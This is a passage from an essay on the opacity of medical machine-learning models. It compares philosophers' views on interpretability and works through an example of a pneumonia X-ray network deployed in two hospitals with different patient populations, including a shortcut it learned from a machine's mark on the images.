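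Sullivan also discusses the pneumonia records from which a readable model learned a misleading pattern about asthma. The most accurate model of those records was a neural network. The researchers did not examine it directly, but they inferred that it had probably learned the same pattern and decided not to use it. Sullivan attributes the problem to a weak link, because the researchers had assumed that patients who were very likely to survive in hospital would also be very likely to survive at home.

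She is right about the cause, but the researchers found the fault by reading a model. Testing the network on more hospital records would not have exposed it, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received hospital treatment. To find it from outcomes alone, someone would have had to send such patients home and see how many died. Reliability indicators based on past accuracy have the same weakness whenever people plan to use a model to change the treatment that produced its data.

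### What people want transparency for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who ask for an interpretable model often want something else, such as a justified decision or an assurance that the model does not discriminate. In her view, interpretability is one possible way to get these things, and people who treat it as the problem to be solved overlook other ways. Grote counts her among the pragmatists, who hold that opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. Krishnan also thinks the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical definition has captured it.

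The case of the American program that predicted the cost of patients' care supports Krishnan, because researchers exposed its racial bias without needing an explanation of any individual score. The asthma case is harder for her. The purpose there was to avoid sending home patients who needed treatment, and a hospital had no ethical way to test that directly. Krishnan can reply that medical knowledge would have been enough without a readable model, but someone would first have had to think of checking asthma.

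If opacity depends on purposes, it also depends on whose purposes they are. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches different people to the questions they need answered. He uses a bank's loan program as his example, but his categories also fit the hospital's heart network:

| Role | In the hospital | What the person mainly asks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The nurse who enters the record and reads off the score | What do the inputs and the output stand for? |
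| Executor | The doctor who decides on treatment | Why did this patient get this score? |
| Decision-subject | The patient | Why did I get this score? |
| Examiner | A regulator | Why does the network give such scores, and does it use data lawfully? |
| Creator | The developer | How does the network calculate the score, and where could I change it? |

Zednik does not think any of these explanations is truer than the others. A description based on weights and one based on blood pressure can both be correct, but the weights are useless to the nurse. His scheme helps show when an explanation has gone to the wrong person. It helps less in judging whether the network is right, since a doctor can know exactly why the network gave a patient 18 per cent and still not know whether that figure is accurate.

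Duede thinks a model's opacity matters when scientists use its output to justify a hypothesis, but not when they use it to find one. In one example of finding a hypothesis, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that describes the knot algebraically. A neural network predicted the signature from the geometry with about 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The mathematicians then identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the predictions, formed a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved it. The proof makes no reference to the network, so its validity doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

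In his other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Geophysicists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities previously thought irrelevant explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then judge the improved theory by its own predictions and its fit with physics.

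Duede says medical diagnosis is different because a doctor acts on the output itself. He thinks past accuracy usually doesn't meet the standard of justification in most sciences, and that nobody has yet established another reason to trust an opaque network. His view is too strict for medicine, where doctors justifiably prescribed aspirin based on its results. But his distinction suggests a safer way to use a network. If a doctor treats its output only as a reason to order a biopsy, the biopsy justifies the diagnosis. This protects patients whom the network wrongly flags, but not those it wrongly clears, who may never have a biopsy.

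Ratti also argues that the importance of opacity depends on the goal, and he describes the loss more precisely, as a loss of control over a method. Scientists have this control if they can establish that the method meets their field's standards, which he calls tracking, and can follow in those terms how it reaches its results, which he calls tracing. Biologists can do both for the standard laboratory method of copying DNA because they know what each step should do and can check it. In his cancer example, an opaque network can therefore be unsuitable for explaining tumours but acceptable for sorting them. Scientists also keep some control over how they build a network, for instance when they decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

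Ratti adds a warning that applies to every view on which opacity depends on purposes. Biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how diseases work. Networks are better at prediction and classification, so researchers who use them may come to put those goals first. The opacity would then seem harmless only because they had stopped asking the questions it prevents them from answering.

### One network in two hospitals

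Suppose a network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. At the hospital that developed it, it catches 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without. A second hospital wants to use it. Suppose that the network performs just as well there, but that fewer of the patients have pneumonia:

| Out of 2,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 100 |
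| Correct alarms | 360 | 90 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of all patients diagnosed correctly | 94% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 49% |

The network is slightly more accurate at the second hospital, but more than half its alarms there are false. Nothing inside the network has changed, so no explanation of how it works would reveal this.

Suppose also that the network partly relies on a mark that portable X-ray machines leave on the image. The first hospital uses these machines mainly for its sickest patients, so the mark is a good clue there. The second hospital uses them the same way now, but plans to use them for everybody next year. The network will then raise many more false alarms. The hospital could not foresee this from last year's results, but it could if it knew that the network relied on the mark.

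Each position would ask the second hospital for something different:

| Position | What it would ask for | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Durán | Good technical tests, a basis in medical knowledge and acceptance by specialists, all reviewed for the new setting | The mark, if it has not yet caused errors |
| Véliz and colleagues | A randomised trial, repeated as conditions change | Changes between trials |
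| Grote | Evidence that the network will work in new conditions, preferably from a design that uses medical knowledge | Changes in the patients that a view of the network does not reveal |
| Sullivan | Strong evidence that the signs it uses indicate pneumonia, because mistakes are serious | The rise in the share of false alarms |
| Krishnan | A stated goal, such as fewer missed cases, and a direct test of it | Faults that the stated goal does not cover |
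| Zednik | An answer suited to each person's question | Whether the network's answers are right |
| Duede | Independent confirmation before treatment | Pneumonia in patients whom the network clears |
| Ratti | A comparison of its diagnoses with clinical and laboratory results | Correct diagnoses that depend on the mark |

The hospital could combine several of these with little effort, and nobody would need to understand the whole network. It could run the network for a few months without showing doctors the results, then compare its outputs with the doctors' diagnoses. This would reveal false alarms, and also missed cases if the doctors examined every patient as usual. Developers could look for shortcuts such as the mark by covering different parts of the X-rays and checking whether the outputs change.

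The hospital would learn little about rare conditions from either check. Durán notes that Humphreys worried about errors too uncommon to affect a system's overall record but serious when they occur. Suppose that only ten of the 2,000 patients have an unusual form of pneumonia and the network detects all ten. A network that missed 26 per cent of such patients would still detect all ten about one time in 20, so the hospital can't rule out a miss rate that high from the trial run. For these patients, a radiologist would have good reason to want to know which signs the network uses.
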